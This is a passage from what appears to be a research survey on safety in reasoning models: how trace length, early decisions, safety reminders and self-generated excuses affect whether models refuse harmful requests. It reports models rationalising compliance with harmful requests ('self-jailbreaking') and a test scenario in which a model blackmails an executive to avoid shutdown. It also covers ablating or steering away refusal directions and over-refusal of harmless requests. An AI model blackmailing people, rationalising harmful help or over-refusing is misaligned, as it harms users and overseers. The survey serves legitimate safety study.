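Long safety reasoning had no clear advantage. The short examples worked about as well as the improved ones, which were more than twice as long. Among the examples with any reasoning, the longest helped least. Zhang and colleagues found that the improved examples mostly added other possible readings of the user's intent, such as curiosity, and that these rarely changed the verdict.

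Small differences in the table may mean little, because the 7B model's harmful compliance depended more on which model generated the traces than on whether the traces were short or improved. It rose from 7.3% to 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the short traces instead of GPT-4o, and from 6.7% to 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the improved traces instead of R1.

The default examples failed mainly because of their content. All of them had passed a safety filter, but in about two thirds, R1 rejected the harmful core of the request and then considered going along with its harmless framing, such as a role the user had asked it to play. Zhang and colleagues call this weak vacillation. They trained the 7B model on three sets of 250 examples. Removing every other risky pattern brought no improvement over the filtered set, but removing weak vacillation too reduced harmful compliance from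 45.0% to 21.0%. Because the sets were the same size, this is good interventional evidence that hesitation in the training data makes a model less safe.

Training on empty traces left harmful compliance at 63.3% in the 7B DeepSeek model but reduced it from 60.0% to 1.3% in Qwen3-14B. When a model trained this way recognised a request as harmful, it skipped the trace and refused. When it didn't recognise the harm, it could start reasoning as usual and give a harmful answer. This is close to what length mismatch predicts, because training had covered only the case in which the model never starts to think. Qwen3-14B may have done better because it already had a mode for answering without thinking. But its programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, so the training also damaged some of its ability to reason about other things.

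### Practice at recovering from bad reasoning

A model that has started reasoning towards a harmful answer needs to be able to recover. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) extends Qi and colleagues' recovery examples to thinking traces. Its method, RECAP, starts some traces with flawed reasoning from another model during reinforcement learning. The inserted reasoning argues for helping with harmful requests and is overly cautious about harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it overrides this reasoning and reaches the right answer.

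The harmless cases are included so that the model has to judge the request itself. If every inserted passage argued for compliance, the model could earn its reward by refusing whenever a trace started oddly. The researchers report that the ability to recover transfers to ordinary use, where nobody inserts text.

RECAP trains a model to change course partway through its reasoning, which the model can't learn from short refusals. It also gives the model practice at noticing bad arguments, so its success would be consistent with both the length mismatch explanation and the explanation that models search for permissive interpretations.

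### Length mismatch or better safety data?

More safety data helps, but it can't account for all of these results. With 1,000 safety examples in every version, average harmful compliance ranged from 4.2% to 40.8% depending on the choice of traces. Zhang and colleagues also compared their 7B model with RealSafe-R1-7B, which was trained on 15,000 safety examples. Their model complied with 6.7% of harmful requests and refused 6.7% of harmless ones. RealSafe-R1 complied with 3.3% of harmful requests but refused 36.0% of harmless ones. The additional examples probably worked in large part by making the model more cautious.

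The success of short traces may not count against length mismatch, because a model trained on them probably also reasons briefly when it meets a harmful request. It would then refuse before it reached the positions that its safety training didn't cover. PreSafe, which trains the decision before the thinking, may avoid the problem in the same way. Both kinds of training can make a model safer whether or not length mismatch is why long traces are dangerous.

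A direct test would compare two versions of a model trained on equally many safety examples with the same arguments. In one version's examples, the refusal would come after about 50 tokens of reasoning, and in the other's after about 2,000. The experimenter would then make both versions answer the same requests, once after 100 tokens of thinking and once after 4,000. If length mismatch is the cause, the two versions should be about equally safe after 100 tokens, but the version trained on early refusals should be much less safe than the other after 4,000. If both became less safe by the same amount, the cause would have to be something other than the length of the safety examples.

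## Resampling experiments on when the decision to refuse is made

Explanations based on drift, attention dilution and the search for excuses all depend on the outcome still being able to change as the thinking trace grows. If refusal or compliance is settled by the end of the first sentence, a longer trace can't change much, and most explanations based on length don't apply. Two studies of small open-weight models tested this and seem to disagree. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the trace affects whether a model refuses. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is largely predictable before the trace gets going, and concluded that the trace mostly rationalises it. However, the two teams studied different requests and resampled different parts of the text.

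### Same request, different traces

Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) collected 1,946 requests from five benchmarks, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They added 500 more borderline requests for the analysis of variation because some models, especially gpt-oss-20b, refused so much of the first set. Each of four models wrote five reasoning traces per request and then five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers per request. A judge model, which saw the request and the answer but not the trace, scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific and convincing help.

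The test compares the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a request with the standard deviation of the five scores that follow a single trace, averaged over the traces. Suppose a request has two traces, and every answer after the first scores 0 while every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0 within each trace but 0.5 across all the scores, so the choice of trace accounts for all of the variation. If the trace made no difference, the two standard deviations would be about equal.

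| Model | Average score | Spread with only the request fixed | Spread with the trace fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled DeepSeek, Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this fall occurs because five scores show less spread on average than 25 do. If every answer were an independent coin flip between 0 and 1, the spread would fall from about 0.49 to 0.43. If nine answers in ten were refusals, it would fall from about 0.28 to 0.17. This effect could explain much of the change in Qwen3-8B, but it could hardly explain the change in gpt-oss-20b, where the spread falls almost to zero.

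Individual requests give more convincing evidence than the averages. One borderline request asked for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy. gpt-oss-20b answered it ten times after each of five traces. It complied almost fully after two of the traces and refused every time after the other three. The model keeps no record of how it wrote a trace, so its answer can depend only on the text in its context and on chance. Swapping the trace while keeping the request the same is therefore a real causal intervention, and for this request it can reverse the outcome.

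Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that if a model refuses a request after every trace, this doesn't prove it decided before it started thinking. It may have deliberated each time and reached the same conclusion, just as five correct solutions to the same sum end in the same number.

### How early the trace settles the outcome

To find out which part of the trace matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence and had the model finish the trace and answer the request ten times from each cut. They used only requests where the trace clearly determined the outcome, with a spread of at least 0.43 across traces and at most 0.03 within them. The averages cover 32 such requests for each of two models.

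In the distilled Llama model, the spread dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence, and stayed low. In gpt-oss-20b, it shrank gradually over the whole trace.

The researchers then took opening sentences from the distilled model's traces and had the model continue from each one 15 times. For the same request, one opening could lead to refusal every time, while another with nearly the same meaning led to compliance nearly every time. The openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Both models may have learned from it to associate certain openings with certain outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that imitating traces can teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function.

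On contested requests, then, longer reasoning has little chance to change the outcome in the distilled model. Drift from the early tokens fits this better than attention dilution or a late excuse, as it did for the traces capped at about 32 tokens. In gpt-oss-20b the outcome stays open for longer, so the model has time to recall a policy or invent an excuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for the decision inside the network. Ablating a single refusal direction largely stops chat models from refusing, but it was less reliable in these reasoning models. The researchers extracted one direction at the end of the prompt and another from the tokens of the trace, then ablated each on 24 requests that all four models normally refused. Both ablations raised compliance in every model. In the distilled Llama model, the average score reached 0.89 with the trace direction but only 0.29 with the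 prompt direction. In gpt-oss-20b, the score stayed at or below 0.56 with either direction, and 40% of the traces never finished when the prompt direction was ablated. Ablation also typically lowered results on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. The two directions mostly had little in common, so refusal in these models probably doesn't depend on one direction at one place.

A steering experiment supports the idea that the trace carries part of the decision. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, took 100 harmful requests that the distilled Llama model refused, and steered its hidden states away from refusal under several conditions:

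| Trace | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

Under steering toward compliance, removing the original trace raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so the trace had been keeping the model from complying in many cases. With the rewritten trace, the model complied in about half of the cases even after the steering stopped. This suggests that the trace does more than put into words a decision stored elsewhere in the model, because swapping it should otherwise have had very little effect. However, these results come from one model, and Yang, Meier and colleagues did not test which sentences in the traces matter.

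### Reading the outcome from the first token

In a study released in June 2026, Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b, and had four safety classifiers vote on whether each final answer was a refusal. Their probe of the hidden state at the first token, described earlier, ranked a refused request above an answered one in 84% to 95% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95). Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally.

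The signal appears late in the prompt. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions, beginning at the start of the user's message. These probes did poorly over most of the prompt but much better at the last few positions before the trace begins. Within the trace, refusals and compliances are easiest to tell apart at the start and end, and hardest in the middle. Five other reasoning models, including a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, showed the same dip in the middle.

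To see whether the rest of the trace still matters, they introduced a measure called continuation variance. For each request, the model wrote eight traces. Ri and colleagues cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, also kept the full version, and sampled eight final answers after each. If a share $q$ of the eight answers are refusals, the continuation variance is

$$4q(1-q).$$

If $q$ is the share of the eight answers that are refusals, $4q(1-q)$ measures how much the answers disagree. It is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split four to four. With six refusals and two compliances, $q$ is 0.75 and the measure is $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. Eight flips of a fair coin would average 0.875, since they don't always split evenly. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning trace, and it kept falling after that.

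An average of 0.2 can describe quite different situations. Each cut trace might lead to the same outcome about 95% of the time. Alternatively, 77% of the traces might always lead to the same outcome while the other 23% are equally likely to go either way, in which case further reasoning could still decide the outcome for a large minority of requests.

The model answers directly after the cut, without writing the rest of its trace, so low continuation variance shows that the text so far determines what the model would answer if it had to stop there. Later thinking could still change that answer, and a low value doesn't establish that it rarely does. For example, a trace could lead to eight refusals when cut at 20% and eight compliances when cut at 60%. The continuation variance would be 0 at both points, although the reasoning in between reversed the outcome.

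Comparing outcomes at different trace lengths is a better test of the conclusion. Ri and colleagues measured error rates at each point where they cut the trace, and found the same pattern as when they switched thinking on and off. Longer portions of the trace made most of the models somewhat more compliant with both kinds of request, but made gpt-oss-20b less compliant. The later part of the trace therefore changes some outcomes.

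Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point had little further effect. Ri and colleagues did this by blocking the end-of-thinking marker and sampling from the remaining tokens, without inserting a word. Jiang and colleagues, who could insert "Wait", had found that forced thinking made distilled DeepSeek models safer. The two studies used different models and requests, but the contrast fits the suspicion that the inserted word caused some of the safety gain Jiang and colleagues saw.

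### Changes of mind in the text

Models often seem undecided in their reasoning traces, raising a concern, considering a harmless reading, then returning to the concern. Ri and colleagues tested whether these switches affect the final answer, using 500 requests, half of them harmful, and four traces per request. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. In a check, all three agreed on 64% of sentences. Wherever a trace switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, the researchers cut it just before and just after the switch and sampled 100 final answers from each cut.

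Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one switch, depending on the model. Of these switches, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. About three quarters came when the outcome was already locked, meaning at least 95% of answers from the earlier cut agreed. With 100 answers on each side, the test would miss shifts of a few percentage points, but shifts that small would give little support to the idea that these passages decide whether the model refuses.

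When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time. Such switches are rare. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.1 per trace, out of 1.2 switches in total, and gpt-oss-20b averaged 0.09 out of 0.32. So gpt-oss-20b switched less often, but more than a quarter of its switches had a significant effect.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the probe because it changes the text while keeping the request fixed. It is also a reason not to treat expressions of doubt in a trace as evidence of deliberation. But a switch covers a whole stretch of text, so editing single sentences can give a more precise answer, as the next section describes.

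### Why both studies can be right

The most important difference between the studies is the choice of requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues followed traces sentence by sentence only for requests where different traces had led to different outcomes. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their requests, including many where the outcome was never in doubt.

The first study's figures show how much this can matter. If every score is 0 or 1, continuation variance is four times the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so the average continuation variance is at most twice the average standard deviation. For the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, that limit is 0.09 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.21 for Qwen3-8B before the models have written any reasoning. Judged by these limits, a value below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace needn't mean that the first fifth settled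 anything. Ri and colleagues used different and mostly harder requests, so their starting values may have been higher, but their curve begins at 20% of the trace and doesn't show them.

The probe has a similar limitation. The hidden state at the first token depends only on the request and that token, so the probe makes the same prediction for any two traces that share both, even if one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. Ri and colleagues also trained it on one trace per request, so it learned to tell requests apart.

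A probe can predict refusals accurately from the request alone even if the reasoning trace decides the outcome for some requests. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 requests, always answers another 45, and refuses the last ten half the time, depending on the trace. A probe that makes the best possible use of the request will be right about 95 times in 100, but it will do no better than chance on those last ten.

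Plausibly, for most requests in these benchmarks, the request itself nearly determines whether the model refuses, so longer thinking changes little. For a borderline minority, the reasoning trace determines it, within a sentence or so in the distilled Llama model and more slowly in gpt-oss-20b. If so, the early-decision explanation is right about most requests, but the rest may account for much of the change in refusal rates when researchers vary reasoning length. Thinking will then look more important on benchmarks with more borderline requests and fewer blatant ones.

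### Predicting the outcome and causing it

The hidden state at the first token may only reflect how blatantly harmful the request is, so even if it predicted refusal perfectly, that wouldn't show that it causes the refusal.

Changing a model's hidden state while keeping the request the same can test whether an early decision controls its later behaviour. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for the decision to call an external tool, not the decision to refuse. A probe could detect the decision before the reasoning, in some cases before its first token. Steering the hidden state along the probe's direction reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. After a reversal, the model often justified the new choice in its reasoning instead of resisting it. This is causal evidence for an early commitment,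 although the low end of the range suggests that a detectable decision can have little influence on behaviour.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how intervening at the first token of the reasoning trace affects refusal. Distilled DeepSeek models nearly always begin their traces with a word like "Okay", even when they go on to refuse. Forcing the trace to begin with the word "Safety" cut harmful compliance from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. Opening phrases of up to eight tokens worked no better overall. Adding a refusal direction to the hidden states only at the first token reduced compliance to 15.0% in the 7B model and 7.4% in the 8B model.

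The researchers also trained an artificial token to encourage safe answers, and its effect depended heavily on its position. Placed directly before the trace, it lowered the 8B model's harmful compliance to 2.2%. A token trained the same way but placed at the start of the user's prompt left the rate at 41.9%, slightly higher than with no token.

The start of the trace therefore causes refusal in these models as well as predicting it. But the intervention shows only that changing the start changes the outcome. The inserted token influences everything the model writes after it, so the later reasoning may also affect whether the model refuses. The token helped less on disguised requests, where harmful compliance in the 8B model was still 23.2%. Yang, Yu and colleagues suspect that such requests interfere at an earlier step, when the model recognizes harm.

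Models don't always decide early. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes at several points in the reasoning of a model deciding whether to act or abstain. Through three quarters of the reasoning, the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than a prediction from the text alone. At the end it rose to 0.976. A late probe may only pick up a conclusion the model has just written, but the low earlier values are hard to reconcile with a decision made at the start.

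### Inserted safety reminders

If the start of a trace has so much influence, a developer might make a model safer by adding a reminder there, or at later points where the model seems about to commit to a response. Several groups have tried this. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that questions such as whether a request violates a safety policy were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones. This correlation doesn't show that the questions make responses safer, since a model that is already going to refuse may be more likely to produce them. Their method, SafeRemind, inserts such questions whenever the model's uncertainty about the next token drops below a threshold, which they take as a sign of commitment. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the distilled 7B model's share of safe responses from 45.0% to 90.5%.

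Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, tested safety reminders on six models that read images as well as text. A separate safety model scored each reasoning step, and when a step scored too low, the method added the phrase "Wait, think safely" to the reasoning. Harmful compliance typically fell by 30 to 60 percentage points, in one case from 63.3% to 5.7%. Reminders in only the first one to three steps were usually enough to keep the rest of the trace safe. Phrases that asked the model to think again without mentioning safety did not work.

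This is consistent with the decision to refuse being made early but not determined by the request alone. It doesn't show whether the reminder improves the model's judgement or just makes it refuse more. Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy on visual mathematics problems barely changed, at 65.0% against 65.2%, but this doesn't settle the question because a model has little reason to refuse a geometry problem.

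Ri and colleagues tested reminders on harmless requests that look harmful as well as on harmful ones. They compared three ways of inserting safety text and six kinds of further training. The results for Olmo-3-7B-Think are typical of the trade-off, though larger than in some other models:

| Change to Olmo-3-7B-Think | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| One reminder at the start of the trace (SafePath) | 30.7% | 49.1% |
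| Reminders when uncertainty drops (SafeRemind) | 32.5% | 44.9% |
| A check for harm every 32 tokens (PSR) | 38.0% | 43.5% |
| Further training on risk-appropriate safety reasoning (RAPO) | 17.7% | 49.9% |

None of the nine methods lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the four models. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples of safety reasoning, cut its over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised its harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. R1-ACT, a method by In and colleagues that trains models to assess harm explicitly in their reasoning traces, raised harmful compliance in three of the four models and over-refusal in all four.

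Ri and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly make models more inclined to refuse. That may be slightly too pessimistic for Olmo. Without reminders, it refused 29% of the harmful requests and 21% of the harmless ones, a gap of 8 points. With SafeRemind, it refused 68% and 45%, a gap of 23 points, so its refusals became somewhat more selective. With the same reminders, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 67% of the harmful requests and 70% of the harmless ones, so it could no longer tell the two sets apart. This was a hard test because most of the harmful requests were disguised and the harmless ones were written to sound alarming.

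How much a reminder increases over-refusal also depends on which harmless requests a study includes. Yang, Yu and colleagues used an easier set of harmless requests and put an eight-token safety phrase at the start of the trace. In Qwen3-8B, harmful compliance on disguised requests fell from 39.8% to 18.4%, while over-refusal rose only from 1.6% to 6.0%. In the distilled models, over-refusal rose much more even on the easy set, from 5.2% to 22.4% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 38.0% in the 7B model. A model that starts with more safety training may need less prompting to refuse, but two model families are too few to establish that.

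Reminders also made the traces look less deliberative. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, all three methods cut the number of switches between refusal and compliance by more than 60%, and also cut the number of switches that affected the answer by more than 60%. With a reminder, the model seems to start reasoning toward refusal and continue that way. If reminders worked by prompting the model to weigh the request, switches that affected the answer would probably become more common.

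### What small open models leave untested

The main results of both studies come from models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. To resample, a researcher cuts a trace and has the model continue from that point. The leading developers hide their models' raw traces, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the strongest models. Ri and colleagues argue against expecting size alone to fix safety failures. They may be right, but training could matter more than size here.

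The two models that Yamaguchi and colleagues followed sentence by sentence differ in size and training. The model whose outcomes settled at once has 8 billion parameters and learned by imitating another model's reasoning traces, with no documented safety training. The model whose outcomes settled gradually, gpt-oss-20b, has 20 billion parameters, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and was trained with deliberative alignment. Any of these differences could explain the contrast. Deliberative alignment may be the cause, because gpt-oss-20b is the only one of the six models in these two studies with documented training to reason about a safety policy, and it was also the model whose reversals during reasoning most often affected the answer. If that training is the reason, results from distilled models will underestimate how much reasoning matters in commercial models trained in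 a similar way. Separating the causes would require testing two models of the same size, one distilled and one trained to reason about a safety policy, on the same contested requests.

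## Rewriting the sentences that argue for compliance

Before fulfilling a harmful request, a reasoning model sometimes writes an excuse for the user, for example that they may be a novelist. If these excuses cause compliance, longer thinking could make a model less safe by giving it more chances to write one. But most changes of stance in a reasoning trace don't change the answer, and excuses may not change it either. Researchers have tested whether excuses affect the answer by replacing them with other sentences, and by training models on traces with the bad reasoning rewritten.

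### Excuses after training on mathematics and code

The most direct evidence comes from a study by Yong and Bach, released in October 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They call the behaviour self-jailbreaking. They gave 313 openly harmful requests to nine open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models had been trained mainly on mathematics, science or code, by imitating reasoning traces, by reinforcement learning, or by both. The reasoning models gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the models they were built from. The threshold was low, since an answer counted as harmful if it contained one useful detail.

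GPT-5 searched the traces for excuses. To check its accuracy, Yong and Bach labelled 250 traces by hand, containing nearly 8,300 sentences in total. GPT-5 flagged 93% of the traces that contained an excuse, and about 94% of the traces it flagged did contain one.

Excuses appeared before only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so they can't explain all of those answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests and writes an excuse before 48 of those answers, which is 60%, the top of the range. Even if the model would have refused all 48 requests without the excuses, it would still have answered the other 32, far more than the original models did.

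Mao and colleagues attribute nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed to self-jailbreak, but their definition covers every case in which the model recognises a risk and answers anyway. In about 38% of all its harmful answers, DeepSeek-R1 decided that the user's purpose was harmless, a share within Yong and Bach's range.

Neither study tests whether longer thinking produces more excuses. Yong and Bach fixed every trace at 500 tokens. If excuses appeared at a constant rate per token, quadrupling the length to 2,000 tokens would raise the share of harmful answers with an excuse from 20% to about 59%, or from 60% to about 97%. Harmful compliance was already near the maximum in the worst models, so it could rise only a little there.

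### Replacing one sentence

Yong and Bach tested how excuses affect the hidden states of one model, s1.1-7B. They first extracted two directions from the hidden states of the chat model it was built from. They found the compliance direction by comparing the chat model's hidden states when system prompts made it answer sensitive questions with those when system prompts made it refuse. They found the perceived-harmfulness direction the same way, using prompts that made the model label requests as harmful or harmless. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so hidden states can in principle shift along one without shifting along the other.

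A hidden state $h_l$ at layer $l$ gets the score

$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l\rangle}{\lVert V\rVert},$$

where $v_l$ is the direction at that layer and $V$ joins the directions from all layers into one long vector. The score is higher when the hidden state points further along the direction.

The experiment then had four steps:

1. The model reasons about a harmful request until it writes an excuse.
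2. The researchers measure how much both scores change between the start and end of that sentence.
3. They return to the start of the sentence, keep all the earlier text, and have the model write a new sentence until GPT-5 no longer labels it an excuse.
4. They measure the change over the new sentence and compare.

They did this for 102 excuses that they had labelled by hand.

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harmfulness |
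|---|---|---|
| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Replacement | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

Every type of excuse raised the compliance score and lowered the perceived harmfulness score. Treating the request as hypothetical raised compliance most (by 4.4), and assuming a benign intent lowered perceived harmfulness most (by 4.1). Speculating about legal exceptions had the smallest effects.

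Because the request and all the earlier reasoning stay the same, this is good interventional evidence that the excuse changes the internal signals. It doesn't establish that the excuse changes the answer, because the measurement stops at the end of the sentence and the scores have no natural unit for judging whether a shift of 3 is enough to prevent a refusal. A sentence about a story may also make the hidden states look more like those for harmless text, even if the network doesn't use the difference.

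Replacing one excuse may also achieve little if the model soon writes another. In one published trace about a website glorifying hate crimes, the model wrote five excuses in 26 sentences.

The model's overall level of perceived harmfulness is harder to interpret than the change, because the level depends on which tokens Yong and Bach used to build the direction. Harmful requests scored as safe when they used reply tokens and as unsafe when they used prompt tokens. In the trace they examined with both versions, the score fell at the excuses each time.

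To test whether the signal affects the answer, the researchers steered the model towards perceived harmfulness immediately after an excuse. Without steering, about 90% of the answers accurately outlined how to carry out the request. Stronger steering towards perceived harmfulness produced more refusals, as did steering away from compliance.

So an excuse lowers perceived harmfulness, and raising perceived harmfulness can restore refusal. These results don't establish that excuses lead to compliance by lowering perceived harmfulness, because a strong enough push towards "this is harmful" might cause a refusal after any sentence, not just an excuse. Applying the same push after a neutral sentence would test this, and applying it to harmless requests would show whether the model still distinguishes them from harmful ones.

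### Fifty examples of safety reasoning

Yong and Bach also tried to repair the model through training. They retrained s1.1-7B from its original chat model, adding 50 examples from STAR-1 to the 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The reasoning in each STAR-1 example gives the type of request, the relevant policy and an explanation of how the request violates it. They did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

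| Model | Harmful compliance, plain requests | Harmful compliance, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 80.2% | 90.7% |
| s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples | 4.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 8B trained to reason | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama 8B with 50 safety examples | 8.1% | 24.6% |

The repaired s1.1-7B did as well as before on science and mathematics tests. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples instead of 50 helped the Llama model little more, and it still complied with 7.8% of plain harmful requests and 21.4% of disguised ones. Reducing compliance with disguised requests probably requires different examples, not just more of them.

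Yong and Bach didn't measure over-refusal, which their training may have increased. When Yang, Yu and colleagues trained models on the full STAR-1 set, over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in the distilled Llama 8B model and from 1.6% to 44.8% in Qwen3-8B. Fifty examples may have a much smaller effect, but part of the safety improvement could still come from a general tendency to refuse.

After the repair, the model still wrote excuses in about 37% of the traces that ended in a safe answer, so an excuse does not always lead to a harmful answer. Yong and Bach think the repaired model is robust to its own excuses because its compliance score is lower.

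The label may also cover both excuses the model accepts and excuses it rejects. In one of the paper's examples of a failed excuse, someone asks the repaired model how to write a computer virus. The model considers discussing viruses in a historical context, then decides that it should refuse even if the user is curious or in an educational setting. Considering an excuse and rejecting it is arguably careful deliberation, but a count of excuses would treat this trace the same as one in which the model accepts the excuse and answers.

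### Training on rewritten traces

Mao and colleagues changed the reasoning in the training data. They had each model reason about 15,000 harmful requests and divided its traces into three parts: noticing a risk, analysing it, and choosing how to respond. A classifier identified how the model had justified answering. The researchers then corrected the traces in one of two ways. In the first, the model kept the part that noticed the risk and rewrote the other two. In the second, it kept the whole flawed trace and added a self-check that found the mistake and led to a safe answer.

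With the second method, a model trained on the whole text also learns to write the flawed reasoning. Mao and colleagues therefore masked that part during training. The model could still read the flawed reasoning as context, but it was trained to produce only the self-check and the answer. They also trained a version without the mask. The table gives harmful compliance for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Automated attacker |
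|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 38.8% | 81.7% |
| Rewritten reasoning | 1.9% | 9.2% | 28.1% |
| Flawed reasoning and self-check, masked | 1.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Flawed reasoning and self-check, unmasked | 5.4% | 22.4% | 59.8% |

In the last two rows, the model saw the same text, and the only difference was whether it learned to produce the flawed part. Learning to produce it more than doubled harmful compliance on all three tests, even though a correction always followed it in training. Perhaps the model sometimes reproduces the bad argument without the correction.

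This supports the view that the content of the reasoning matters, but it doesn't show that excuses in particular cause the harm. More than half of the flawed traces relied on a warning, so the harm could come from learning that a warning is enough. The main results also don't cover over-refusal, which is a concern because all the training requests were harmful. Training hardly reduced general ability. Qwen3-8B averaged 81.3% on science, mathematics and programming tests before training, 79.9% with the rewritten reasoning and 80.8% with the masked self-check.

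### Why handwritten edits can understate an effect

Researchers can also edit a trace directly, for example by inserting their own sentence and checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the idea in the sentence may be unimportant, or the model may have ignored the sentence because it would never have written it at that point.

*Thought Branches* compared different kinds of edits in tests of harmful actions. In the main scenario, a reasoning model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Models sometimes blackmail the executive. A second scenario tested whistleblowing.

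The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting an alternative. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different models' traces or from the same model's traces in other contexts. They also resampled the model's reasoning from the insertion point and chose a sentence with the desired meaning, so that the model could plausibly have written it there without intervention.

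The first three kinds of edits had effects near zero on average. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail or whistleblowing. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose the insertion points at random.

Part of the difference is that models more often ignored the handwritten sentences, which were less natural. In the blackmail scenario, the model carried on as if nothing had happened after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. In one trace, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on discussing the executive's keycard. But overall, the model changed its immediate plan about equally often after both kinds of sentence (64.7% and 67.4%). The handwritten sentences may have caused more temporary changes, after which the model returned to its original plan. The resampled sentences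 may also have been more specific to the situation, so their naturalness may not explain all of their effect.

Removing an idea is harder than adding one, because the model can express it again later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the rest of the trace, then measured how much the outcomes had changed. Statements about the model's own survival, which a reader would naturally take as the explanation for the blackmail, usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Removing them had almost no measurable effect on what the model did, changing the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two possible outcomes and the model blackmailed the executive half of the time, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

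The excuses a model makes for users could be similar. Yong and Bach's replacement sentences meet the standard for a fair edit, since the model wrote them in context. The next step would be to remove any excuse that returns as the model continues from each replacement, then count refusals. This would need a control, because rejecting every excuse also selects traces in which the model was already likely to refuse. The replacements should therefore be neutral sentences that don't argue for refusing.

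### Excuses that follow a decision

If a model is already inclined to comply before it writes an excuse, longer traces could contain more excuses without being any less safe. Yong and Bach's own data suggest that this happens. At the last token of the prompt, s1.1-7B already had a much higher compliance score than the chat model it was trained from. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that the refusal signal at the first token of the trace was weaker in distilled DeepSeek models than in chat models from the same families. Both differences appear before the model has written any excuse, so no excuse in the trace can have caused them.

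*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found something similar with hints in multiple-choice questions. It tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for cases where a hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it. A probe on the hidden states before the reasoning began predicted these cases about as well as a small language model that read the whole trace. The comparison isn't very demanding, because the most obvious clue, a mention of the hint, was missing from those traces.

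Even if the leaning comes first, the text may still help to produce the answer. *Thought Branches* tested this with traces in which a distilled DeepSeek model had followed a misleading hint without mentioning it. The researchers copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt that had no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So reasoning that results from a bias can also bias the answer. An excuse could likewise result from the model's leaning and help turn that leaning into a harmful answer.

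Reinforcement learning can lead a model to make excuses for its behavior even when training doesn't reward the excuses. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how it develops in Llama 3 8B. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests or, in other versions, for harmless preferences such as taking a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They did not reward or penalize the reasoning directly. At test time, they gave the model written principles that opposed what it had learned.

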